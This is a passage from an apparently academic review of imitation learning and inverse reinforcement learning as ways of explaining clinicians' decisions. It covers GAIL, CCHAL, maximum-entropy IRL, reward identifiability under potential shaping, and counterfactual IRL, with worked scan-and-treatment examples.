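After training there are two networks to inspect. The discriminator looks the more promising, because it scores individual actions. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives the formula for the best possible discriminator. In Ho and Ermon's convention, where high scores mean the learner, it is

D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

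where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. While the apprentice still scans only B, D is 0 for scanning A and 1 for scanning B, which tells the apprentice exactly what to change. Once the apprentice has changed, D is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = ½ for scanning A, and also ½ for not scanning B. A perfect match makes it one half wherever the expert goes.

The discriminator's scores now do not explain why the expert scans A rather than leaving A unscanned. We would need to compare the scores of the two actions, but neither expert nor apprentice ever leaves A unscanned. The formula therefore gives 0/0 for that action, and a real network's output would depend on arbitrary details of training. If the expert scanned A only some of the time, both actions would score one half. The scores are useful during training because they reflect the learner's remaining mistakes, so they carry no information once the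 learner makes none.

Others have noted that GAIL's scores are not the expert's reward. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL recovers no reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which builds on GAIL, says that the learned rewards may not correspond to a true reward, although they serve to match the expert's occupancy measure.

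That leaves the policy, which in Ho and Ermon's experiments is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and therefore 10,000 weights between those layers alone. It gives only the probability of each action in each situation, as a perfect behavioural clone would. When the state is hidden, the network must also summarise the history, and Hüyük and colleagues note that GAIL then has the same black-box problem as behavioural cloning.

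### InfoGAIL: grouping the demonstrations

Hüyük and colleagues describe InfoGAIL, a 2017 extension of GAIL, as a method that groups similar demonstrations to explain why behaviour varies. It gives the policy an extra input, a hidden code, and trains the policy to behave differently enough under each code that one can infer the code from the behaviour.

Suppose the record mixes two doctors with equal numbers of patients, one who scans only A patients and one who scans only B patients. Half of all A patients get a scan, and so do half of all B patients. Plain GAIL would learn to scan each kind half the time, which neither doctor does. With two codes, the policy can represent both doctors. If one A patient got a scan and another did not, we can then explain the difference by the two styles of practice.

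This is more than GAIL offers, but it does not explain either decision. The code does not show why the first style favours A. It also has no label, so a person has to look at the behaviour and decide what each group has in common. Because the method infers the group from the actions, using the group to explain an action is circular unless the same doctor's other decisions support the assignment. InfoGAIL also needs live trials, so it could not learn from the doctors' files alone.

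### Intent that shifts during a case

Recent work removes the need for trials and lets the grouping change partway through a case. In the doctoral dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (defended May 2026), Islam argues that a clinician's intent changes with the patient's condition, so a single reward or policy for the whole case is too coarse.

Energy-based distribution matching (EDM), a method from 2020, adds a term to the ordinary cloning loss that favours policies that make the recorded states likely. Estimating that likelihood normally requires live trials of the policy, but EDM derives a distribution over states from the policy network's own outputs. It can therefore learn offline. However, the calculation leaves out the environment's dynamics, so there is no guarantee that the policy would lead to those states.

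THEMES (2025), which Islam helped to develop, applies EDM to parts of a case. It cuts each record into phases in which the measurements behave similarly. It then groups these segments and learns a policy for each group, assigning each segment to the policy that best predicts its actions. Finally, it infers a reward over combinations of phase and policy, uses that reward to redraw the phases, and repeats. In data from a tutoring program, one student stayed in a single phase, while another passed through phases 2, 6, 1, 2, 6 and 3. Islam interprets the second student's record as a sign of shifting intentions.

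The phases allow a better comparison for a single decision. A doctor's choice in the tenth hour of a case can be compared with other doctors' choices in the same phase, which may show that it was ordinary for that phase even if it was unusual overall. But the term "intent" overstates what the algorithm finds. It groups segments by how well a policy predicts their actions, so two doctors who skip a scan for opposite reasons can end up in the same group. The phases are numbered but come with no description of what they mean, and Islam acknowledges that the study of students offers only limited interpretation of the evolving rewards.

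The dissertation's newest method, CCHAL, gives each individual decision a weight. One part of the weight is the decision's estimated share of the credit for how the case turned out. The other, called criticality, measures whether successful and unsuccessful cases diverge at this point. For a patient at risk of septic shock, the method finds the 15 most similar moments among at-risk patients who recovered and the 15 most similar among those who went into shock, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actions taken in the two sets. With two possible actions, the score before a final rescaling is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 if clinicians treated 12 of the 15 in the first set and 3 of the 15 in the second, and 0 if they treated 12 in both.

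A high score identifies a decision worth asking about, which none of the earlier methods in this line of work does, but it does not show the clinician's reason. The score depends on how other patients fared, which the clinician could not have known. The patients who recovered may also have been less ill, and comparing only patients who started in the same risk group reduces this problem but does not remove it.

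CCHAL's advantage in prediction is also less clear than it first appears. On records from the Christiana Care hospitals, it has an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.614 for THEMES, but an earlier chapter reports 0.725 for THEMES on records from the same hospitals. Cloning is a weak baseline because it scores about 0.50, the level of chance, on all three clinical data sets.

Islam illustrates CCHAL with one patient from Christiana Care, whose vital signs were abnormal before any treatment began. The clinician first treated the patient 486 minutes after arrival, whereas CCHAL recommended treatment after 65 minutes and THEMES after 92. Islam presents the seven-hour difference as a case for earlier intervention, but cautions that experience, workflow and the information available all shape what clinicians do. If the recommendation is right, the method may have learned to do better than this clinician,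 which is a success for apprenticeship learning. But the recommendation cannot explain why the clinician waited, which someone reading the file would want to know.

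## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward function

Abbeel and Ng used reward weights only to match a driver's performance. Inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense is the problem of recovering the reward itself.

Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They hoped to use the answer to teach skills to machines and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

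### From actions back to rewards

Take the simplest case, in which the reward depends only on the state and the expert always takes the same action a* in state s. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's condition from the definition of the Q-value. The expert is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

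Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the long-run reward the expert collects from s′ onwards. The reward for the current state drops out because the expert collects it whatever the action. V is a linear function of the rewards, so each alternative action adds one linear inequality, and the rewards that satisfy them all form a region rather than a single solution. That region always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good.

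Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. As a heuristic, they proposed picking, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives. Linear programming finds such a reward efficiently. But the heuristic makes every expert look decisive, so a doctor who thought the scan was a close call would appear to have cared a great deal about it.

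Strict optimality also suits real records badly. If doctors scan 30 of 100 patients with the same history, a strictly optimal doctor must have been exactly indifferent between scanning and not scanning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced optimality with a graded preference. They looked for a probability distribution over whole paths that reproduces the expert's average feature totals and is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer is

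P(path) ∝ exp(w · f(path))

where f(path) lists the path's feature totals and w holds the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

When outcomes are uncertain, most researchers use a later version called maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular formulation in the field at the time. It gives a *softmax* policy, in which the probability of an action rises with its Q-value:

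π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

The number λ, often called the temperature, sets how random the choices are. As λ approaches zero, the policy always takes the best action and Q becomes the ordinary Q-value. The function V is a softened maximum that is higher when several options are good.

Fitting the model to a record takes five steps, here for a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

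1. Start with any weights w.
2. Solve the equations for Q and V, by applying them over and over until the numbers stop changing.
3. Convert the Q-values into a policy with the softmax formula.
4. Compute the feature totals this policy would produce on average, and subtract them from the expert's totals.
5. Raise the weight of each feature the expert collects more of, lower the others, and return to step 2 until the totals match.

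The difference computed in step 4 is the slope of the fitting objective, so the procedure moves towards the weights that best fit the record. Step 2 needs the environment dynamics, which a researcher with enough data can estimate by counting how often each action led from one state to another.

Economists derived the same equations independently, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They assume the decision-maker always picks the best action, but each action's value includes a random private shock that the researcher never sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models have the same Q-values and policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. But they explain a single visit very differently. If a doctor skips a scan that was likely under the model, the reason is a consideration missing from the file in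 the economists' version, and chance in the machine-learning version.

### The case for recovering a reward

A reward function can be much shorter than the policy it produces. Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves. A policy table would need an entry for each move, and each destination would need its own table. Their reward function had 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and used the same weights for every destination. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model based on the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. The researchers could also convert the weights into seconds, which shows how much driving time a taxi driver treats as equivalent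 to a hard left turn.

A reward function can also apply to situations that are not in the record, which a cloned policy has no basis for handling. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences in 2022 and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Similarly, if we knew how doctors weigh cost against early diagnosis, we might be able to predict what they would do if scans became cheaper.

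Rawat and Rust also report the largest application they know of, in Google Maps. It learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This is strong evidence that recovered rewards are useful, but this one has 360 million parameters, so nobody can read it as a list of what travellers want. The argument that recovered rewards carry over to new conditions is also stronger than the evidence for it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed research on how people choose routes and plan their days, and found few tests against real interventions or on new road networks. They warn that a reward which reproduces current behaviour may still mispredict how people respond to a toll or a road closure.

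### Scan or wait: two rewards, one policy

Suppose a doctor is in the state "unsure" and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Scanning gives a reward of 2 and ends the case. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves the doctor with the same choice at the next visit. The Q-value of scanning is 2. The Q-value of waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the best plan after waiting is to scan at the next visit. The doctor scans because scanning has the higher Q-value.

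Now choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. If the potential is 5 for "unsure" and 0 for the end of the case, the reward for scanning becomes 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −3, and the reward for waiting becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The Q-value of scanning is then −3, and the Q-value of waiting is −0.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.2.

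| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for scanning | 2 | −3 |
| Immediate reward for waiting | 0 | −0.5 |
| Q-value of scanning | 2 | −3 |
| Q-value of waiting | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| Best action | scan | scan |

The doctor prefers scanning to waiting by 0.2 under both rewards, but the motives are nearly opposite. Under the original reward, the doctor scans because a scan is worth having. Under the shaped reward, the doctor dislikes scanning much more than waiting, and scans only because waiting would add the cost of another visit and delay something that has to happen anyway. A reader who took the immediate rewards as the doctor's reasons would explain the same decision differently depending on which reward function the software happened to return.

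The example works because shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it never changes their order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds for any potential. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, alters the optimal policy in at least one environment.

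For softmax policies, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward produces this policy with v as its softened value:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

They also explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. Magnac and Thesmar had proved the equivalent result in economics in 2002, as Kang notes in restating both. Data from more patients would not help, because these proofs already assume the researcher knows the policy exactly.

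The ambiguity does the most harm when we use the reward to predict decisions under new rules, which is where a reward was supposed to be most useful. Suppose the clinic changes its rules so that the case closes after this visit, whatever the doctor does. The original and shaped rewards both match the old record perfectly, but if each action keeps the same reward under the new rule, the original predicts a scan (2 against 0) and the shaped one predicts no scan (−0.5 against −3).

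*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that all the rewards that fit the data still give the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. It extends the earlier results with valid confidence intervals for these differences. A hospital could therefore estimate how much worse a rule of never scanning would be by its doctors' own standards, without knowing which reward is the true one.

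### The log-odds a clone already gives

Someone defending the method might reply that the immediate rewards are the wrong thing to read. What matters for the decision is the difference in Q-values, which is the same under both rewards and directly addresses why the doctor scanned rather than waited. Under the softmax model, however, this difference contains nothing new. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives

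Q(s, scan) − Q(s, wait) = λ · log [π(scan | s) / π(wait | s)]

The right-hand side is λ times the *log-odds* of the two actions, which any cloned policy supplies.

With λ = 0.1, the softened Q-values in the example are 2 for scanning and about 1.813 for waiting, which is slightly above the ordinary 1.8 because V includes a bonus for keeping both options open. The difference of 0.187, divided by 0.1, gives log-odds of 1.87, so the doctor scans 87% of the time. Someone who counts 87 scans in 100 such visits can compute the log-odds of about 1.9 directly from that count. Explaining a scan by saying that scanning had the higher Q-value therefore only repeats that doctors usually scan in such visits.

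The units of the reward also come from an assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that behaviour does not separately determine the size of the rewards and the temperature λ, so researchers usually set λ to 1. With λ at 1 and the rewards still at 2 and 0, the doctor would scan only 28% of the time, because the model gives a bonus for randomness at every visit and a doctor who waits collects it again at the next one.

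*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if nothing restricts the reward, one can clone the policy and use the logarithm of each action's probability as that action's reward. In the example, after multiplying by λ, the reward is −0.014 for scanning and −0.201 for waiting. These numbers reproduce the doctor's behaviour exactly, but they measure only how common each action is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for finite data too, cloning with a given family of policies is the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning with the logarithms of those policies as the candidate rewards.

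Anything more than the log-odds has to come from assumptions. These can be about the reward (for example, that it depends only on cost and early diagnosis), the doctor's beliefs about the patient, or the dynamics the doctor expects. Such assumptions can make a model testable. The taxi model's 22 weights had to account for thousands of trips at once, so they could have failed to predict new routes, but they didn't. Many other rewards would have predicted the same routes, though, and the reason to prefer this one as an account of the drivers is the assumption that they care about these 22 things.

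### A reward describes a task

Even the right reward function would not explain why this patient had no scan, because the same function applies to every patient and every visit. With the values from the first toy example, 1 unit for a scan and 3 for catching an impairment early, the doctor should scan some patients and not others. Explaining this decision also requires knowing how likely the doctor thought it was that this patient was impaired, and how that belief relates to the ratings in the file. A decision depends on the reward, the belief and the expected dynamics together, and the method estimates only the reward.

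An occasional oversight does little harm to the fitted reward, because the softmax model treats it as noise, but repeated mistakes do more. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is not in their interest. If doctors at one hospital regularly forget to check an earlier scan, the fitted reward will make it look as if they don't care about earlier scans.

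Actions that were never available cause the same problem, and Tran and colleagues list them among the things a flexible reward can absorb. The ADNI data probably contain many such actions. Suppose doctors are indifferent and would scan at half of all visits, but the study's schedule allows an MRI at only half of the visits and the model does not include the schedule. Scans would then appear at 25% of visits. The log-odds are ln(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.1, so with λ at 1 the fitted Q-value of scanning is 1.1 units below that of not scanning, even though the doctors are indifferent.

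### Goals and irrationality

A method that allows for mistakes by estimating both what a person wants and how they plan can't separate the two from behaviour alone. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p applied to R gives the observed policy π.

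For any policy and any reward, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line: let the planner return π whatever the reward is. So even a complete record of a doctor's decisions excludes no reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme pairs that always fit, and each can account for the doctor who ordered no scan:

- The doctor wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The doctor wants to do exactly what the record shows, and does it.
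- The doctor wants to do anything but what the record shows, and gets it wrong every time.

These accounts are absurd, but preferring the simplest account that fits does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three extreme pairs consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so it is about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person, with realistic goals and realistic biases, is more complex. Any sensible account also has a mirror image, with both the goals and the planning reversed, that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any more complex.

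Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state these results for "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this problem may not shrink as we watch the doctor in more clinics. Seeing enough different clinics can narrow down the reward if the doctor is perfectly rational, but when the doctor's rationality is unknown, a suitable planner can account for whatever the doctor does in each new clinic.

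People may still be able to know each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a learning method needs some of them built in. A colleague who suggests that the doctor forgot the scan is relying on them too. A researcher who presents a recovered reward as a doctor's goal should therefore state which assumptions ruled out the alternatives.

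### What further assumptions buy

**A reference action.** Economists usually remove the shaping ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines fixes the reward of replacing the engine. Kang explains how to calculate the remaining rewards. Suppose waiting earns 0 in the scan example, and the record has scans at 86.7% of visits. By the softmax formula, Q(wait) = V + 0.1 × ln 0.133 = V − 0.201. Waiting leads back to the same state, so Q(wait) is also 0.9V. Hence 0.1V = 0.201 and V is about 2.01. Then Q(scan) = V + 0.1 × ln 0.867, which is 2.0. A scan ends the case, so its immediate reward is also 2.0.

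The method recovers the right number because waiting has a reward of 0 in the example. If the researcher fixes scanning at 0 instead, the same record implies that waiting has a reward of -0.2, and the doctor appears averse to delay rather than eager for scans. Kang correctly calls the rule a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it can represent any observed policy. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that the choice affects predictions under new dynamics and any interpretation of the reward's structure. A reference action therefore gives a unique answer, but that answer is only as believable as the value assigned to the action. For medicine, the same paper suggests the better-grounded option of fixing the average reward in each state from data on how patients fared under standard care.

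**Several environments.** Observing doctors with the same reward under different conditions can rule out rewards that a single record can't. For example, a doctor who still scans under the rule that closes the case after one visit can't have the shaped reward. Changing the discount would also distinguish the two rewards. At γ = 0.5, the original reward still favours scanning, by 2 to 1, whereas under the shaped reward waiting for ever gives a total of −1 and scanning gives −3. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discounts, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same false reward, the two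 records can't rule that reward out.

This recovers a reward without anyone having to specify part of it in advance. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a version in which a machine works through a series of tasks, and a person demonstrates the task whenever the machine's choice surprises them. For doctors, it is hard to find environments that differ while the reward stays the same. Two hospitals with different waiting times for scans may also have different budgets and ideas of good care.

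Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method related to GAIL, is designed to separate reward from potential within a single environment. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, the outcome of each action is certain, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum. The progression of illness is uncertain, so medical records fail at least the second condition.

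**Sets of feasible rewards.** A researcher can also report every reward that fits the data instead of choosing one. In the scan example, waiting forever earns ten times the reward for waiting once, so a doctor who always scans is optimal whenever R(scan) ≥ 10 × R(wait). Both rewards in the table satisfy this, and so does the reward that is zero everywhere. Kim and colleagues build such sets from several imperfect demonstrators. The researcher sets a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, and the method keeps only the rewards compatible with every limit. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. With suitable coverage, the set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if nobody in the data was close to optimal.

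The researcher can keep to what the record supports by making only statements that hold for every reward in the set, without having to choose one reward. For the doctor who always scans, "scanning now was at least as good as waiting" holds for every reward in the set, but "the doctor valued the scan for itself" does not. The limits on imperfection also allow for some decisions being mistakes. But someone has to supply those limits, and they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative rewards, such as one that is equal everywhere, can stay in the set, so they add criteria when they need a single reward.

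The last option, **joint inference**, estimates the reward together with the person's biases or beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences along with specific planning biases, such as short-sightedness and a tendency to discount the near future too steeply. Such a model can identify a doctor who keeps postponing a worthwhile scan as a procrastinator who values the scan, rather than as someone who dislikes it. Of the four options, only this one can attribute a decision to a mistake. However, it can find only the biases that the researchers included, and any other bias still ends up in the reward.

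Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can also explain the same decisions. In the earlier example, a scan lowers the doctor's reward by 1 unit, and the doctor scans half of the patients with a given history. Under the softmax model, this doctor is indifferent, so the probability of impairment times the benefit of an early diagnosis must equal 1. If the doctor puts the probability at 0.2, the benefit is 5 units. If the doctor puts it at 0.5, the benefit is 2. Researchers usually determine the benefit by assuming that the doctor's beliefs match the dynamics estimated from the record. The doctor's own estimate at each visit would make this assumption unnecessary, but the scan records don't include it.

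## Making rewards readable: predicted outcomes and limits on rationality

A recovered reward explains little by itself, since many rewards fit the same record and one reward has to account for every visit. Two related methods keep the reward and try to make it explain more. The first defines the reward by how each action would affect the patient. The second fixes the reward in advance and estimates how imperfectly the doctor pursues it.

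### Scoring what each action would do

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, start from the idea that doctors compare what would happen to the patient under each option. Their method, *counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), therefore makes the reward a weighted sum of predicted outcomes:

R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h]

Here Y(a) lists the patient's measurements at the next step if the doctor takes action a after history h, and w holds one weight for each measurement. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

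Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a tumour. Tumour size and side effects are each scored from 0 to 1, and lower is better for both, so both have negative weights.

| | Tumour | Side effects | Score with weights (−0.3, −0.7) | Score with weights (−0.7, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.43 |
| No treatment | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.39 | −0.51 |

A doctor with the first pair of weights cares more about side effects and prefers not to treat, while one with the second pair cares more about the tumour and prefers to treat. Bica and colleagues describe the second doctor as treating more aggressively.

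We can infer little about the weights from a single decision. If they are −u for the tumour and −v for side effects, treatment scores higher by 0.2u − 0.2v. A decision to treat therefore shows only that u is greater than v, and weights of (−0.51, −0.49) explain it as well as (−0.99, −0.01). Decisions about patients with different trade-offs narrow the range of possible weights. If the same doctor also treats someone whose tumour would shrink by only 0.1 while side effects rose by 0.3, u must be more than three times v.

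These scores cover only the next step, but the choice also depends on later rewards. The first doctor prefers no treatment by 0.08 on the next step. If leaving the tumour alone lowers the total later reward by 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted loss is 0.099. This is more than 0.08, so the doctor treats.

### Learning the weights from records

CIRL adapts Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to recorded data, where nobody can try out a new policy. Its features are the outcomes that a model trained on the records predicts for each action. As in the original algorithm, each round moves the weights in the direction that would close the gap between the policy's feature totals and the experts'. The procedure stops when the gap is below 0.001 or after 50 rounds, and returns the weights whose policy came closest to the experts' totals.

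Predicting what each action would do is harder than ordinary prediction because doctors don't choose treatments at random. If they tend to treat patients whose tumours have been growing for some time, and these patients are also more likely to have severe side effects, simply comparing treated with untreated patients may make treatment look harmful. To make the two groups more comparable, Bica and colleagues use an existing model, the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, which learns a summary of each patient's history that contains as little information as possible about the treatment given.

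CIRL also has to estimate the outcome totals of policies that nobody has tried. For a policy π, let μ(h, a) be the discounted outcome totals to expect after taking action a now and following π afterwards. Then

μ(h, a) = φ(h, a) + γ · E[μ(h′, a′)]

where φ(h, a) is the list of predicted next outcomes, h′ is the history with the action and those predictions added to it, and a′ is the action π takes next. If the predicted tumour size is 0.6 and the total from the next step onwards is 3.0, the total from now is 0.6 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.57. A recurrent network learns these totals by repeatedly comparing the two sides of the equation. Because the outcome model can predict what follows any action, the method can evaluate policies quite unlike the doctors'. An earlier offline method by Lee and colleagues needed a starting policy that already resembled the expert's.

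### When the doctor knows more than the file

The outcome predictions rest on three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment the patient received. *Overlap* means that after any history, each action has some chance of occurring, so doctors must sometimes treat similar patients differently. The most important assumption, *no hidden confounders*, means that the record includes every factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

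A hidden factor can make a doctor's priorities look reversed. Suppose the aggressive doctor, with weights (−0.7, −0.3), sees that a patient is frail and expects treatment to raise side effects to 0.9 rather than 0.5. Treatment then scores −0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.55, against −0.51 for no treatment, so the doctor doesn't treat. If the file doesn't mention frailty, the outcome model still predicts side effects of 0.5. Under that prediction, only a doctor who cares more about side effects than about the tumour would withhold treatment, so a series of such patients would make an aggressive doctor look cautious.

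The same error occurs if the doctor is wrong about the treatment. CIRL uses the outcomes that the data support, regardless of what the doctor expected, so it represents a false expectation as a preference. Bica and colleagues say they do not assume that doctors calculate these quantities, only that the weights describe how they "effectively" behave. That does not establish what this doctor thought the treatment would do.

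### A simulated clinic and a real one

Bica and colleagues first tested CIRL on 10,000 simulated patient histories, where they knew the expert's weights. Treatment reduced the tumour and increased side effects, and both depended on the previous five steps. The expert's choices were partly random, which satisfied the overlap assumption but prevented any method from matching every action.

Across ten runs of each method on an expert with true weights of −0.3 and −0.7, CIRL's estimates came closest. A variant with an ordinary prediction model also gave side effects more weight, but its estimates varied much more between runs. A variant that used only the current measurements failed to recover the weights.

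CIRL matched 81.8% of this cautious expert's actions and 75.5% of an aggressive expert's when both planned far ahead (γ = 0.99). With γ = 0.5, the figures were 89.5% and 73.2%. The best alternative was 2 to 9 percentage points behind in each case. These are good results, but the simulated experts had exactly the kind of reward CIRL looks for, and the data included everything that influenced treatment.

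The test on real data used 6,631 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. CIRL gave the greatest weight to reducing temperature, followed by white blood cell count, and matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions. The alternatives matched between 70.1% and 77.5%. Bica and colleagues note that fever and a high white cell count are warning signs of sepsis, and that doctors often stop antibiotics when both return to normal.

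The medical explanation is plausible, but the accuracy is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The comparison did not include a behavioural clone or the rule "repeat the last action", which can predict treatment well without considering outcomes. All these patients had antibiotics at some point, so the weights also cannot explain why other patients never received any.

### Cooler is not always better

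A linear reward can't express the wish to keep a measurement within a range. If the reward rises as temperature falls, 34°C scores higher than 37°C. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection to CIRL and to linear rewards in general.

Chang and colleagues' alternative keeps the predicted outcomes but replaces each weight with a curve. The reward is the sum of these curves, one per measurement, so a clinician can inspect each on its own graph. They fitted the curves using a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

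In a sepsis simulator with a curved true reward, CIRL's policy earned −7.64, while the new method's policy earned −0.89 and the expert earned −0.88. With a linear true reward, the three scores were close, at 1.63, 1.68 and 1.71 respectively. So the choice of reward shape matters a great deal when the expert wants to keep a variable within a middle range.

Chang and colleagues then used 9,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to study how doctors treat low blood pressure. They compared curved and linear rewards within their own method, so they tested linear rewards rather than the original CIRL algorithm. Both versions matched about 75% of the doctors' actions, but their rewards differed sharply. The curved version gave higher rewards to an average arterial pressure between about 65 and 100, in line with clinical guidance. The linear version rewarded lower levels of consciousness and lower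 systolic pressure, even though the treatment is meant to raise blood pressure. It also recommended only fluids, never the drugs that raise blood pressure.

The curves wrongly gave a high reward to a systolic pressure of around 200, which Chang and colleagues attribute to how their model extends a curve beyond the usual range. Much of the accuracy came from pulling the policy towards a behavioural clone of the doctors early in training, rather than from the reward. Without that pull, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. A high share of matched actions, including CIRL's 83.4%, is therefore weak evidence that a recovered reward is right.

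### What the weights explain about one patient

CIRL identifies the factors in a single case better than a bare reward does. For the cautious doctor in the tumour example, shrinking the tumour adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the reward for treatment, and side effects subtract 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The loss is larger than the gain, which directly explains why the doctor did not treat, as long as only the next step counts.

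It can also give a threshold. With the other predictions unchanged, the cautious doctor would have treated if the prediction for the untreated tumour had been above about 0.87 instead of 0.6. But a recurrent network produces this prediction from the patient's history, and a reader can't see which earlier measurement would have had to differ to change the decision.

Accounting for later rewards adds more black boxes. CIRL uses one recurrent network to find the best policy for each set of weights and another to estimate that policy's outcome totals. The future loss of 0.099 that overturned the doctor's immediate preference would have come from such a network. The estimated totals help a little, because they can show that treating now means less tumour and more side effects over the whole course of the illness, but they do not show how the network arrived at those amounts.

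The weights are also the same for every patient and every time step, a limitation that Bica and colleagues acknowledge. If a doctor becomes more cautious as a patient weakens, CIRL averages the doctor's early and late priorities, and the average may not accurately describe either.

### Fixing the goal and learning the limits

Inverse decision modelling, the framework of Jarrett and colleagues, describes a decision-maker by a set of parameters, such as a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about how the world works. The researcher fixes some of them as a standard of good decisions and learns the others from recorded decisions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the case in which the researcher learns only the reward.

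Often, though, an investigator already has a view of what the reward should be. A hospital may know roughly what a scan costs and how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. It can then hold the reward fixed and ask how the doctors' behaviour differs from the behaviour that would maximise it.

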